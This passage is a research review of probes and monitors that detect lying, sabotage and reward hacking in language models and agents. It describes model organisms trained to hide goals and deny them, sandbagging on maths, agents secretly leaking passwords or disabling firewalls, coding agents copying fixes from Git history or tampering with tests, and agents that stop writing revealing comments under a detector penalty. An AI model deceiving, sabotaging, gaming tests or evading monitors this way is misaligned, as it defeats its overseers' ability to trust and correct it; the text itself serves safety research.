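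Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open-weight model organisms trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many were built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose self-reports are also unreliable. Without special training, it falsely reported having four of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. For two Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5%.

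### Thirteen organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues built new organisms to deal with this problem. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected the model's responses under it, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses without the prompt. One organism assumes that the user is a woman and denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English, but not in other languages, and denies that too. They tried seven behaviours in each of two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One combination failed because the organism didn't lie consistently, which left 13 organisms.

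The organisms reason openly about the hidden behaviour and deny it only in their answers. In the lie-detection tests, the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. But they had also trained the models on this kind of reasoning, so the models might have been repeating it without holding the belief. They therefore tested the gender and maths organisms on new tasks that depended on the belief but didn't mention it. One task was to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the intended belief in 60% of such cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. These results are better evidence of belief than there was for most earlier organisms, though they still rely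 partly on reasoning text.

For comparison, the researchers also told 31 ordinary open-weight models to lie about trivia they knew. The models had between 2 billion and about 1 trillion parameters. There were 64 prompts for lying and 64 for honesty, and half of the lying prompts told the model to maintain the lie if challenged. The researchers tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe averages its score over the tokens of the answer.
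- The Did-You-Lie probe is the researchers' own follow-up probe, which reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier ignores activations and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after 50 questions that have nothing to do with the answer.
- The reasoning judge is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the chain of thought and the answer but not the system prompt.

The first three did much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. These are the medians:

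| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The balanced accuracies understate the probes' performance, since an AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests, and the trained liars' scores evidently fell in a different range. The two probes have the same median AUROC, so the Did-You-Lie probe's lead in balanced accuracy seems to come mostly from a threshold that transferred better.

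The probes also failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompt about the user's gender without fine-tuning the model, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was already at chance, while the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. The Apollo probe apparently didn't generalise to this kind of lie, whereas fine-tuning weakened the Did-You-Lie probe.

The reasoning judge did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers had kept only lies where the model's reasoning clearly showed that it believed otherwise, and the judge could read that reasoning. The judge would do much worse on a model that lies without writing about it first. On Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no separate reasoning, it scored only 0.53 even when the model was told to lie.

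More capable models were easier to catch when told to lie. For all four detectors, balanced accuracy rose with a general measure of the model's capability (rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71). Extending this trend to models with hidden goals would be risky, because the models trained to lie all had about 27 billion parameters and came from two closely related base models.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of several tools in an audit, even if it detects something that only tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that it can support confident claims about belief, such as that there is at least a 95% chance that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach.

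### Sabotage that a text monitor can miss

*Telling FIBS*, published four months later, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The researchers trained probes on the 163,016 transcripts described earlier, half of which contain a contextual falsehood, and tested the probes on AI agents that were sabotaging their tasks.

In the 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, an agent has an ordinary job, such as handling a customer's bank payments. In half the episodes, its system prompt also tells it to complete a hidden side task. The 628 tasks from BashArena involve programming or running a computer system, with side tasks such as leaking passwords or disabling the firewall. After each action, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and took the probe's contrast score. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked the first action that served the side task. That action and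 all later ones in the episode counted as sabotage, and all other actions, including those in honest episodes, counted as harmless.

The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models monitoring the agents' visible actions. The gap was wider at a strict 1% false-positive rate, where the covariance probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor using Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from Moonshot. The probe also costs far less to run.

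The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the text monitors saw neither the agent's system prompt nor its reasoning. When Kimi K3 was the agent, its earlier reasoning stayed in the context that the probe read. The agent had also processed the system prompt, so its activations could carry the instruction to do a side task. A probe that detected only this instruction would score well without recognising any sabotage. If 90% of the harmless steps came from honest episodes and 10% came from sabotage episodes before the sabotage began, its AUROC would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The probes probably detect more than the instruction, because in one plotted episode the score crosses the threshold just as the sabotage starts, although the instruction was there all along.

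The text monitors had an advantage with Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3 Ultra, which often mentioned the side task in their visible text or commands, but Kimi K3 rarely did. Monitors from OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to score because the models refused many requests or the providers blocked them. When the researchers counted refusals and blocks as alarms, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol caught more of Kimi K3's sabotage on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-positive rate than any probe did. The researchers chose the thresholds for this comparison using the test episodes, which wouldn't be possible in deployment.

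Adding training data kept improving the probes, up to the full set. Spreading the same number of transcripts over more kinds of deception made surprisingly little difference, changing the average AUROC by at most 0.015 when there were 15,000 or more transcripts. All the probes did much worse on the smallest models.

### Lies that leave no evidence in the transcript

The sabotage was visible in the agents' actions, but the researchers needed other tests for hidden beliefs. In one, they chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to a different answer. On the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe almost perfectly separated honest answers from those that went against the model's earlier belief. The model's yes/no preference, meaning how much more probable it made a reply admitting the lie than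 one denying it, also separated them almost perfectly. On two of the three Nemotron-3 models, the probe did better than the preference.

Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. However, the researchers used only the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most or least false, which made the test easier and left out 81% to 92% of each model's answers. For at least one model, the honest answers came from only two questions, so a probe could have distinguished them partly by topic.

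Thresholds transferred much better here than in Cooney and colleagues' experiments. Using a threshold set on honest training transcripts, the axial probe flagged 86% to 100% of the false political answers from the four larger Qwen models, with a false-positive rate of at most 4%.

The most direct challenge to Cooney and colleagues' conclusion comes from their own organisms. *Telling FIBS* tested the seven behaviours on Qwen 3.6 27B and added an organism called Bird Labs, which steers certain users towards a fictional cloud provider of that name. As described earlier, the researchers compared each organism's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of other goals, after removing the reasoning and asking "Did you respond truthfully?". These are the results for false denials whose reasoning had shown the goal:

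| Organism | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, model's own yes/no preference | Lies the probe caught at a 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Avoids harm to animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
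| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The catch rates are less impressive than the AUROCs, and their median is 40%. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain goal and asks about it once, using a detector that catches 40% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate. If the model denies the goal and the detector flags the denial, the chance rises to 69%. If the detector doesn't flag it, the chance falls only to about 6%. Such a detector could help an audit, as the weak hope requires, but an unflagged denial provides far less assurance than the strong hope requires.

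The model's own yes/no preference did as well as the probe at the median, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. This score requires only that "No, I did not respond truthfully" was somewhat more probable after a lie than after an honest denial, not that the organisms confessed. For these organisms, reading the activations therefore had no overall advantage over reading two output probabilities, which requires no training. However, a model may be able to control this preference more easily than its activations. A similar method did no better than chance when Anthropic tried it on a sleeper agent. That model had reasoned about whether to reveal its goal before it replied, whereas the model in *Telling FIBS* had no chance to reason first.

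The topic of the question could also have helped both methods, because the lies were about the organism's own goal and the honest denials were about other goals. To rule this out, the researchers compared two organisms that both denied having the same goal, though one of them did have it. The probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, while a monitor that saw only the denials would have had little basis for telling them apart. However, this result is for Bird Labs, the easiest organism in the table.

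### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of metric. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold, and *Telling FIBS* emphasises AUROC. On the seven organisms both studies used, the axial probe caught a median of 37% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate. That corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about (0.37 + 0.98)/2 ≈ 0.68, close to the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. This comparison is rough because the two thresholds were set differently, and a looser one might have improved the axial probe's figure.

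There is still a real difference in AUROC. When *Telling FIBS* compared the probes more directly, without a follow-up question for the axial probe, the medians were 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe:

| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Four based on *AuditBench* | about 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Two that assume the user's gender | about 0.83 | 0.95 |
| One that underperforms at maths | about 0.74 | 0.70 |

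The axial probe is more flexible and reads more activations, but single-layer linear probes trained on the same FIBS transcripts also did fairly well, with medians from 0.74 to 0.86 in the four deeper layers tested. Compared with the best of those layers, the axial probe's design accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap. The remaining 0.11 or so could come from the larger and more varied training data, the choice of honest answers for comparison, or the organisms. Cooney and colleagues averaged over both base models, while *Telling FIBS* used only Qwen 3.6, where the gender beliefs had carried over better to new tasks.

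In this comparison, the context also still included the model's reasoning, and the axial probe read the tokens in which the organism acknowledged its goal. When the reasoning was removed and the follow-up question added, the AUROC dropped from 0.95 to about 0.82 on the gender organisms but stayed at about 0.91 on the four *AuditBench* organisms. The probe may therefore have relied on written acknowledgments for the gender organisms, but apparently not for the *AuditBench* organisms.

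The Bird Labs model raises a different difficulty, because it has a hidden goal with only some of its users. The researchers trained it to recommend the provider Bird Labs when a line in the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, and to behave like the original model when that line says "free". It recommended Bird Labs for 158 of 159 questions about GPUs from enterprise users and none of 159 from free users. It told both groups that it did not have the goal, but as noted earlier, the probe flagged almost none of the denials to free users.

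The researchers attribute this to a different persona on the free tier that doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the probe is correct not to flag these denials as lies. An auditor who posed as a free user would still be misled, while enterprise customers kept getting slanted advice. Cooney and colleagues defend the search for hidden beliefs partly by arguing that a model with a sophisticated plan may need to be aware of its goal in many contexts, but a model whose goal applies to only one kind of user doesn't need that.

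The researchers explain the poor result on the maths organism similarly. They suspect that it doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal when someone simply asks about it. When they put a maths question and the organism's own wrong answer in the previous turn, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The same test raised the AUROC on all eight organisms, with Bird Labs on the enterprise tier.

The wrong answer may have made the organism's goal more salient. But it also put evidence of underperformance into the transcript, which made the later denial more like the contextual falsehoods in the probe's training data. The honest denials used for comparison followed questions on other subjects, so the difference in topic could also explain part of the rise.

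Other evidence suggests that the probe missed something. On the original denials, the probe's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.80 for an activation oracle and 0.72 for the model's own yes/no preference. Just before each of these denials, the organism had also written in its reasoning that it was trained to underperform. Cooney and colleagues count such reasoning as evidence of belief, but acknowledge that an organism trained to write it may not believe it. If the organism believes what it wrote, the probe missed 95% of its lies at a 2% false-positive rate. Otherwise, many of those denials were not lies, and the labels in both studies are wrong for this organism.

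## Detecting misbehaviour while an agent works

An agent runs commands and edits files over many steps, some of which can't be undone. A monitor therefore has to recognise a failure early enough for a person or software to stop it, whereas a detector checking a single answer, such as a denial, can wait until the answer is finished.

### Onset and lead time

One example of misbehaviour is reward hacking by coding agents. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), researchers usually build realistic coding tasks by copying a public software project, resetting it to a version from before a bug was fixed, and rewarding the agent if its patch passes hidden tests. The copy's Git history, which records changes to the project, may still contain the real fix. In one case from *Maco-RL* (2026), an agent retrieved the fix from the history, edited the faulty function and checked the result.

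The table below shows an invented example of a similar hack that takes ten steps. A hypothetical probe scores each command after the agent writes it but before the software runs it.

| Step | What the agent does | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the bug report | 0.04 |
| 2 | Opens the faulty function | 0.06 |
| 3 | Writes a script that reproduces the bug | 0.05 |
| 4 | Tries a fix, which fails | 0.15 |
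| 5 | Lists the Git history | 0.45 |
| 6 | Searches the history for the bug's number | 0.62 |
| 7 | Opens the change that fixed the bug | 0.81 |
| 8 | Copies the fix into the function | 0.93 |
| 9 | Runs the tests | 0.58 |
| 10 | Submits the patch as its own work | 0.74 |

The onset is the first step that belongs to the failure. Here it is step 6, where the agent starts looking for the fix. The harmful act is the step that the monitor should prevent, in this case the copying at step 8. Then

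lead time = step of the harmful act − step of the first alarm

At a threshold of 0.7, the first alarm comes at step 7, so the probe detects a failure already under way, with a lead time of one step. At 0.4, the alarm comes at step 5, before the onset, so it is a forecast with a lead time of three steps. But honest programmers also search the Git history, for instance to find out when a bug appeared, so this threshold would probably interrupt a lot of honest work. At 0.9, the lead time is zero, and the alarm helps only if the software holds the command back until the probe has scored it. A probe that first raised the alarm at step 9 would detect the hack only after it had happened.

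Identifying the onset and the harmful act takes some judgement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out that an agent may open a file out of curiosity rather than to cheat. If the agent in the table was already looking for the fix at step 5, the alarm at that step detected misbehaviour rather than forecasting it, although the lead time is the same. If the harmful act is submitting the patch, the lead time at a threshold of 0.7 is three steps instead of one.

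The time available also depends on the kind of failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that run into an obstacle such as a broken tool, conceal the failure, and do something else without reporting it. The false report at the end may come many steps after the problem began, whereas an agent can delete a database with one command.

Average lead time covers only the failures that a probe catches, so it means little without the true-positive and false-positive rates. Lead time also cannot be worked out from an AUROC over steps. The sabotage tests in *Telling FIBS* count every step from the harmful act onwards as positive. If the harmful act came at step 8 of 10, a probe that flagged only steps 9 and 10 would catch two of the three positives but would be too late to prevent the act. The FIBS probes detected the first harmful act just after it happened, possibly in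 time to stop the next.

Sometimes no single step looks suspicious. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, studied attackers who build trust over several turns before they steer a model towards something harmful. Each change of phase moves the model's activation, so its total path is much longer than in an ordinary conversation. Adding five measures of this path raised detection from 76.2% to 93.8% on synthetic conversations. Those figures are for whole conversations, and the path grows with every turn, so they don't show how early an attack would be detected.

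### HackTrace and the choice of label

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when Qwen3-8B took shortcuts on competitive programming problems. The agent had up to three turns. In each turn, it wrote up to 600 tokens, including complete files, and then saw the test results. The test file was writable in one version of the task and read-only in the other.

The prompts encouraged cheating. Both included the instruction to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY", and the read-only prompt added that printing the expected outputs would count as success. Taking a shortcut did not violate the prompt, although the designers ultimately wanted a general solution. Honest and cheating rollouts share the same prompt, which is an advantage over many deception datasets. Jiang and colleagues also computed the AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results,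 so a probe could not score higher by detecting which problems are easy to cheat on.

To label the rollouts by behaviour, GPT-5.4 examined the final files and test results for four kinds of shortcut: tampering with the tests, hard-coding the expected outputs, adding special cases for the visible inputs, and bypassing the evaluation. A human annotator agreed with the final labels on 97% of 305 rollouts. An attempt counts as cheating whether or not it works, so the label still applies if an agent deletes one failing test but then fails another.

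Whether the training labels counted all attempts as positives or only successful ones made a large difference when the agent could edit the tests. Of the 11,003 attempts in that part of the training data, only 294 succeeded, meaning they passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Counting only successes as positives labels the other 10,709 attempts as harmless. HackTrace's main probe ranked attempts with an AUROC of 0.981 when trained with attempts as positives, but only 0.650 when trained with successes as positives. For a follow-up probe, the AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.149, far worse than guessing. On read-only tests, where most attempts succeeded, the gap was small or absent. Attempts are also the natural target for an early warning, since nobody knows yet whether the shortcut will work.

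*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* used a third kind of label. The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained a classifier to tell which version had produced the activations. During reasoning, the classifier's score started high and declined on Llama 3.1 8B, while on Qwen2.5 7B it rose towards the end. Every token from the hacking version had the same label, including tokens in honest passages, so the score may reflect which version is running and can't show when a particular hack began.

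### What HackTrace reads and what it adds

HackTrace's main probe scores each token in the agent's final turn with a weighted sum of its activations from layers 18 and 24 of the model's 36, then averages the eight highest scores. Unlike a follow-up probe, it needs no extra run of the language model. A combined version adds other ways of pooling the activations and 22 simple features of the finished files, such as whether the code contains the expected outputs.

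The next table gives results on finished turns. Each detection rate uses a threshold set on half of the test problems and applied to the other half.

| Monitor | AUROC, editable tests | AUROC, read-only tests | Shortcuts caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackTrace, activations only | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92% | 3 ms |
| HackTrace, combined | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99% | 8 ms |
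| Follow-up probe on the final files | 0.990 | 0.998 | 91% | 31 ms |
| 22 features of the files, no activations | 0.991 | 0.973 | 75% | 1 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, asked whether the files cheat | 0.672 | 0.995 | 68% | 36 ms |

The file features do better than the activations when the agent can edit the tests. In that setting, checking only whether the test file has changed gives an AUROC of 0.920. On read-only tests, 93% of the cheating solutions contain a comment mentioning the shortcut. A monitor that can wait for the finished files can therefore catch most of this cheating without a probe, although combining the file features with the activations is clearly best at a strict threshold. The activations' more distinctive advantage is that they are available earlier.

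To test this, Jiang and colleagues applied the same probe partway through the final turn. They compared it with a follow-up probe that interrupts the agent at the same point:

| Share of final turn written | HackTrace, editable | Follow-up, editable | HackTrace, read-only | Follow-up, read-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.904 | 0.623 | 0.517 |
| 25% | 0.896 | 0.907 | 0.716 | 0.599 |
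| 50% | 0.940 | 0.914 | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| 75% | 0.950 | 0.879 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| 90% | 0.975 | 0.924 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| 100% | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

On read-only tests, the probe is weak at first and improves as the agent writes the code, so it seems to detect a shortcut under way. On editable tests, the high early scores could be forecasts, but the probe also has access to earlier turns, in which the agent may already have tampered with the tests. On average, 52% of the whole episode is over when 10% of the final turn is written. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads all the text up to the same token would help to show whether the early scores are forecasts.

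These figures measure the distance to the end of the turn, not lead time. Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that the figures don't measure the time since a shortcut began or establish detection before the act. A reading halfway through the turn does come before the software runs the files. Jiang and colleagues measured 25.5 milliseconds per token, so the second half of a 600-token turn takes just under eight seconds. Software could stop the agent in that time, but a person would hardly have time to read the code.

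The activation probe also worked on less leading prompts. Removing the invitation to cheat from the read-only prompt cut the share of rollouts with shortcuts from 22% to 0.9%. At its old threshold, the probe caught 73% of those 37 shortcuts and flagged only 0.1% of the honest rollouts. With editable tests, removing "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" barely changed the shortcut rate, which was still 19.5%. The probe caught 82% of these shortcuts, with a false-positive rate of 3%.

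Transfer to another coding environment was much less reliable. On short Python problems, the main probe's AUROC dropped to 0.634, while a version that used attention to weight the tokens scored 0.917. Cross-validation on the original problems had favoured the main probe, so it did not predict which probe would transfer better.

### Asking about honesty after the code is written

The follow-up probe in these comparisons comes from Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who used it to discourage reward hacking during training. As Jiang and colleagues describe the method, the question "Did you respond truthfully?" is added after the finished files, so the probe detects a shortcut only after the agent has written it. The result can still be used to change the reward, although it comes too late to prevent the shortcut.

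Jiang and colleagues rebuilt one of Taufeeque and colleagues' environments, in which the model sees only one of the tests. They trained Qwen3.5-4B ten times without a penalty and ten times with one. Without the penalty, seven runs ended in reward hacking, two ended with the model solving nothing, and one counted as honest even though its code didn't pass all the tests on any problem. With the penalty, seven runs ended honestly, two ended in reward hacking, and one ended with the model solving nothing. On average, the code passed all the tests on about 1% of problems without the penalty and 28.5% with it.

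In the main programming environment, they used a reward of the form

reward = R − λψ

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the probe's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accurate detection isn't enough if λ is small. In one set of runs, HackTrace gave successful shortcuts an average score of 0.88 and failed attempts 0.16. With λ = 0.5, a successful shortcut still earned 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, while failing earned −0.08, so cheating remained worthwhile. About 81% of passing solutions were shortcuts, the same as with no penalty. With λ = 10, the same scores would give −7.8 for the shortcut and −1.6 for the failure.

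At that strength, HackTrace cut the share of shortcuts among passing solutions from 85.1% to 1.5% on new problems with correct tests. Honest passes rose from 8.3% to 30.8% of attempts. A follow-up probe trained on the same labels allowed somewhat more cheating (3.9%) and kept slightly more honest passes (32.8%).

An earlier follow-up probe, trained on less complete labels, shows how false alarms can discourage honest solutions. Late in training, its penalties took an average of 1.99 points from honest, passing solutions, which earned only 1 point for passing. By step 360, the agent submitted an empty solution in 90% of attempts. It had almost stopped cheating, but its honest passes had fallen to 2.2%.

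A penalty based on word counts failed differently, because the agent largely stopped writing the comments that revealed its shortcuts, and the detector's AUROC on passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. HackTrace's probe, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects reward hacking without a probe, including hacks that don't appear in the written reasoning. It cuts the reasoning short, makes the model answer, and measures how much reward the answer gets. A model that exploits a loophole can get the reward with little reasoning. This method, too, checks existing reasoning rather than forecasting misbehaviour.

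### Eighteen indicators instead of one score

When a probe detects "misalignment", a reviewer still has to work out what it has found. In *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) split misaligned behaviour into 18 smaller mental processes, which they call misalignment indicators, and detected them with linear probes. Different behaviours, such as strategic deception, deliberate underperformance and self-preservation, can involve different indicators. For training data, the researchers built an automated system that wrote high-level plans and generated multi-turn conversations from them.

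The probes were also tested on other kinds of data, including established misalignment benchmarks, behaviour drawn out by automated questioning, and natural harmless conversations. Across five misaligned behaviours, they reached an AUROC of 0.935 on these benchmarks, matching a strong language model acting as a judge, and had a low false-positive rate on harmless conversations. This is good evidence that the probes generalise beyond the generated conversations, but an AUROC for recognising misaligned behaviour doesn't measure whether the alarm comes before the harmful act.

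Using separate probes for different warning signs could plausibly help a reviewer judge an alarm because, unlike a single score, they can indicate what to check. Suppose an agent is about to delete a log file. If a probe for concealment responds, the reviewer can check whether the log contains something embarrassing, and if a probe for worry about being shut down responds, whether the agent has recently read about its replacement.

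Probe names could also mislead reviewers. A "concealment" probe might respond to any mention of passwords, and a reviewer who sees a convincing label may look less carefully than one who sees only a number. Adding probes also increases the chance of a false alarm. If 18 independent probes each had a 1% false-positive rate, at least one would fire on about 17% of harmless cases. Keeping the combined rate at 1% would require a rate of about 0.06% for each probe.

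HackTrace offers some evidence that a detector can be readable without losing much accuracy. Jiang and colleagues translated activations into word probabilities and fitted a classifier that ended up using 48 tokens. Some, such as "hardcoded" and "expected", raised the score, while others, such as "candidate" and "current", lowered it. The classifier's AUROC was 0.990 on passing solutions from agents trained in nine different ways. It still scored 0.969 on code that contained none of the giveaway words, so it wasn't relying only on telltale comments.

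Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, report that showing chatbot users information from the model's activations helped them judge how its behaviour was drifting, for example towards flattery. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to reviewers who have to approve or block an agent's next command. A direct test of whether such information improves reviewers' decisions would give them the same alarms with and without it, and compare how many harmful commands they blocked and how many harmless ones they allowed.

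### Deception among several agents

Many deception datasets consist of transcripts in which a model was simply told to lie. Participants at a workshop run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, concluded that these transcripts were too easy or too unlike realistic deception to be informative. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* lists social deception games as one alternative, because their rules make clear who is deceiving whom.

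*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a game in which some players are secretly impostors. The agents deceive one another over many turns because doing so helps them win, without being instructed to make any particular false statement. Probes trained on other data detected this deception extremely well. Detecting deception during play is a harder test than detecting a lie that the prompt demanded, but it doesn't establish that the probes could predict an impostor's next move.

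A small LessWrong study, *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal*, had much worse results. It trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise agents that had been instructed to collude. The AUROC was about 0.60 to 0.66, and only 0.55 to 0.60 on scenarios left out of training. No layer was reliably better than the others. The model is small, and a different kind of probe might do better. But the probe did poorly even though it only had to detect an instruction that was in the agent's context from the start, not forecast when the agent would act on it.

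## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can detect a failure by reading information that plays no part in causing it. Suppose a model's activations have only two coordinates, a and b, and each is always 1 or −1. The model refuses a request if a is 1 and complies if a is −1. No later computation reads b, but b equals a on 95% of prompts. A probe that reads only b will predict refusals with 95% accuracy. Setting b to zero would make the probe useless but wouldn't change any of the model's answers.

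Networks can carry information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes could still tell the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, depending on the network's design, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 80% to 83% for networks trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs.

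Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to 60–63%. A modern language model has learned to predict text of every kind, so it probably carries far more information that a given answer doesn't need than these networks did.

### Removing the probe's direction

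One way to test whether a model uses what a probe reads is to remove the probe's direction by projection:

h' = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The fraction measures how far h extends along w. Subtracting that multiple of w makes w·h' zero, so the probe gives every input the same score. The model then continues computing from h'. In the example, the probe on b has w = (0, 1). Removing this direction turns (1, 1) into (1, 0), and the model still refuses.

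If the output does change, something along w affects it, but the probe may also read things that have no effect on the output. Suppose researchers had computed w in the example by difference in means. The mean activations are (1, 0.9) for refusals and (−1, −0.9) for compliance, so w points along (1, 0.9), with nearly half its weight on the second coordinate, b. Removing this direction changes the activation (1, 1) to about (−0.05, 0.06), and the model complies. Across all prompts, 95% of the answers flip, even though b has no effect on them.

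Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the parts of a real truth probe that the model uses from the parts it doesn't. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. They ranked the 16,384 features by how strongly the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists.

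Removing between 16 and 54 of the shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed from "False" to "True". The shared features may therefore control how often the model says "True" without representing whether a statement is true.

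If removing a direction doesn't change the model's behavior, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have a backup pathway. Suppose the model in the example refused whenever a + c was positive, where c was a copy of a. Removing a alone would change no answers, even though the model uses it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that language models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A later layer can also write the removed direction back into the residual stream.

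Removing a direction can also damage the model. The direction may carry other information that the model needs. Zero may also be far from the usual values of w·h. If w·h normally lies between 5 and 9, for example, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any in their training, and that alone may change the output. Setting w·h to its average value disrupts the model less. Researchers also check that the model still works otherwise. In the experiment on Gemma 2, the model kept giving valid "True" or "False" answers throughout.

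### Amnesic probing

After one removal, a new probe can often read the same property from other directions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore repeat the removal in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They train a linear probe, remove the directions it uses, train another probe on what remains, and continue until no probe beats always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. The rest of the model then makes its prediction from the reduced activations.

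One study tested BERT, Google's 2018 language model, by removing the directions that encode grammatical properties from the vectors that feed its word-prediction step. For comparison, it also tested removing the same number of random directions. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
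|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

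Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by about 4. This is good evidence that the word-prediction step uses part-of-speech information. Probes could also read phrase boundaries well, but removing those did not lower word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property lowered word-prediction accuracy, though six cases are too few to establish a general rule.

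The drop in accuracy after removing grammatical relations came mostly from general damage to BERT's vectors. The procedure removed 738 directions from vectors with only 768 coordinates, and removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave each removed property back as an extra input and retrained the prediction step. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for the other five properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

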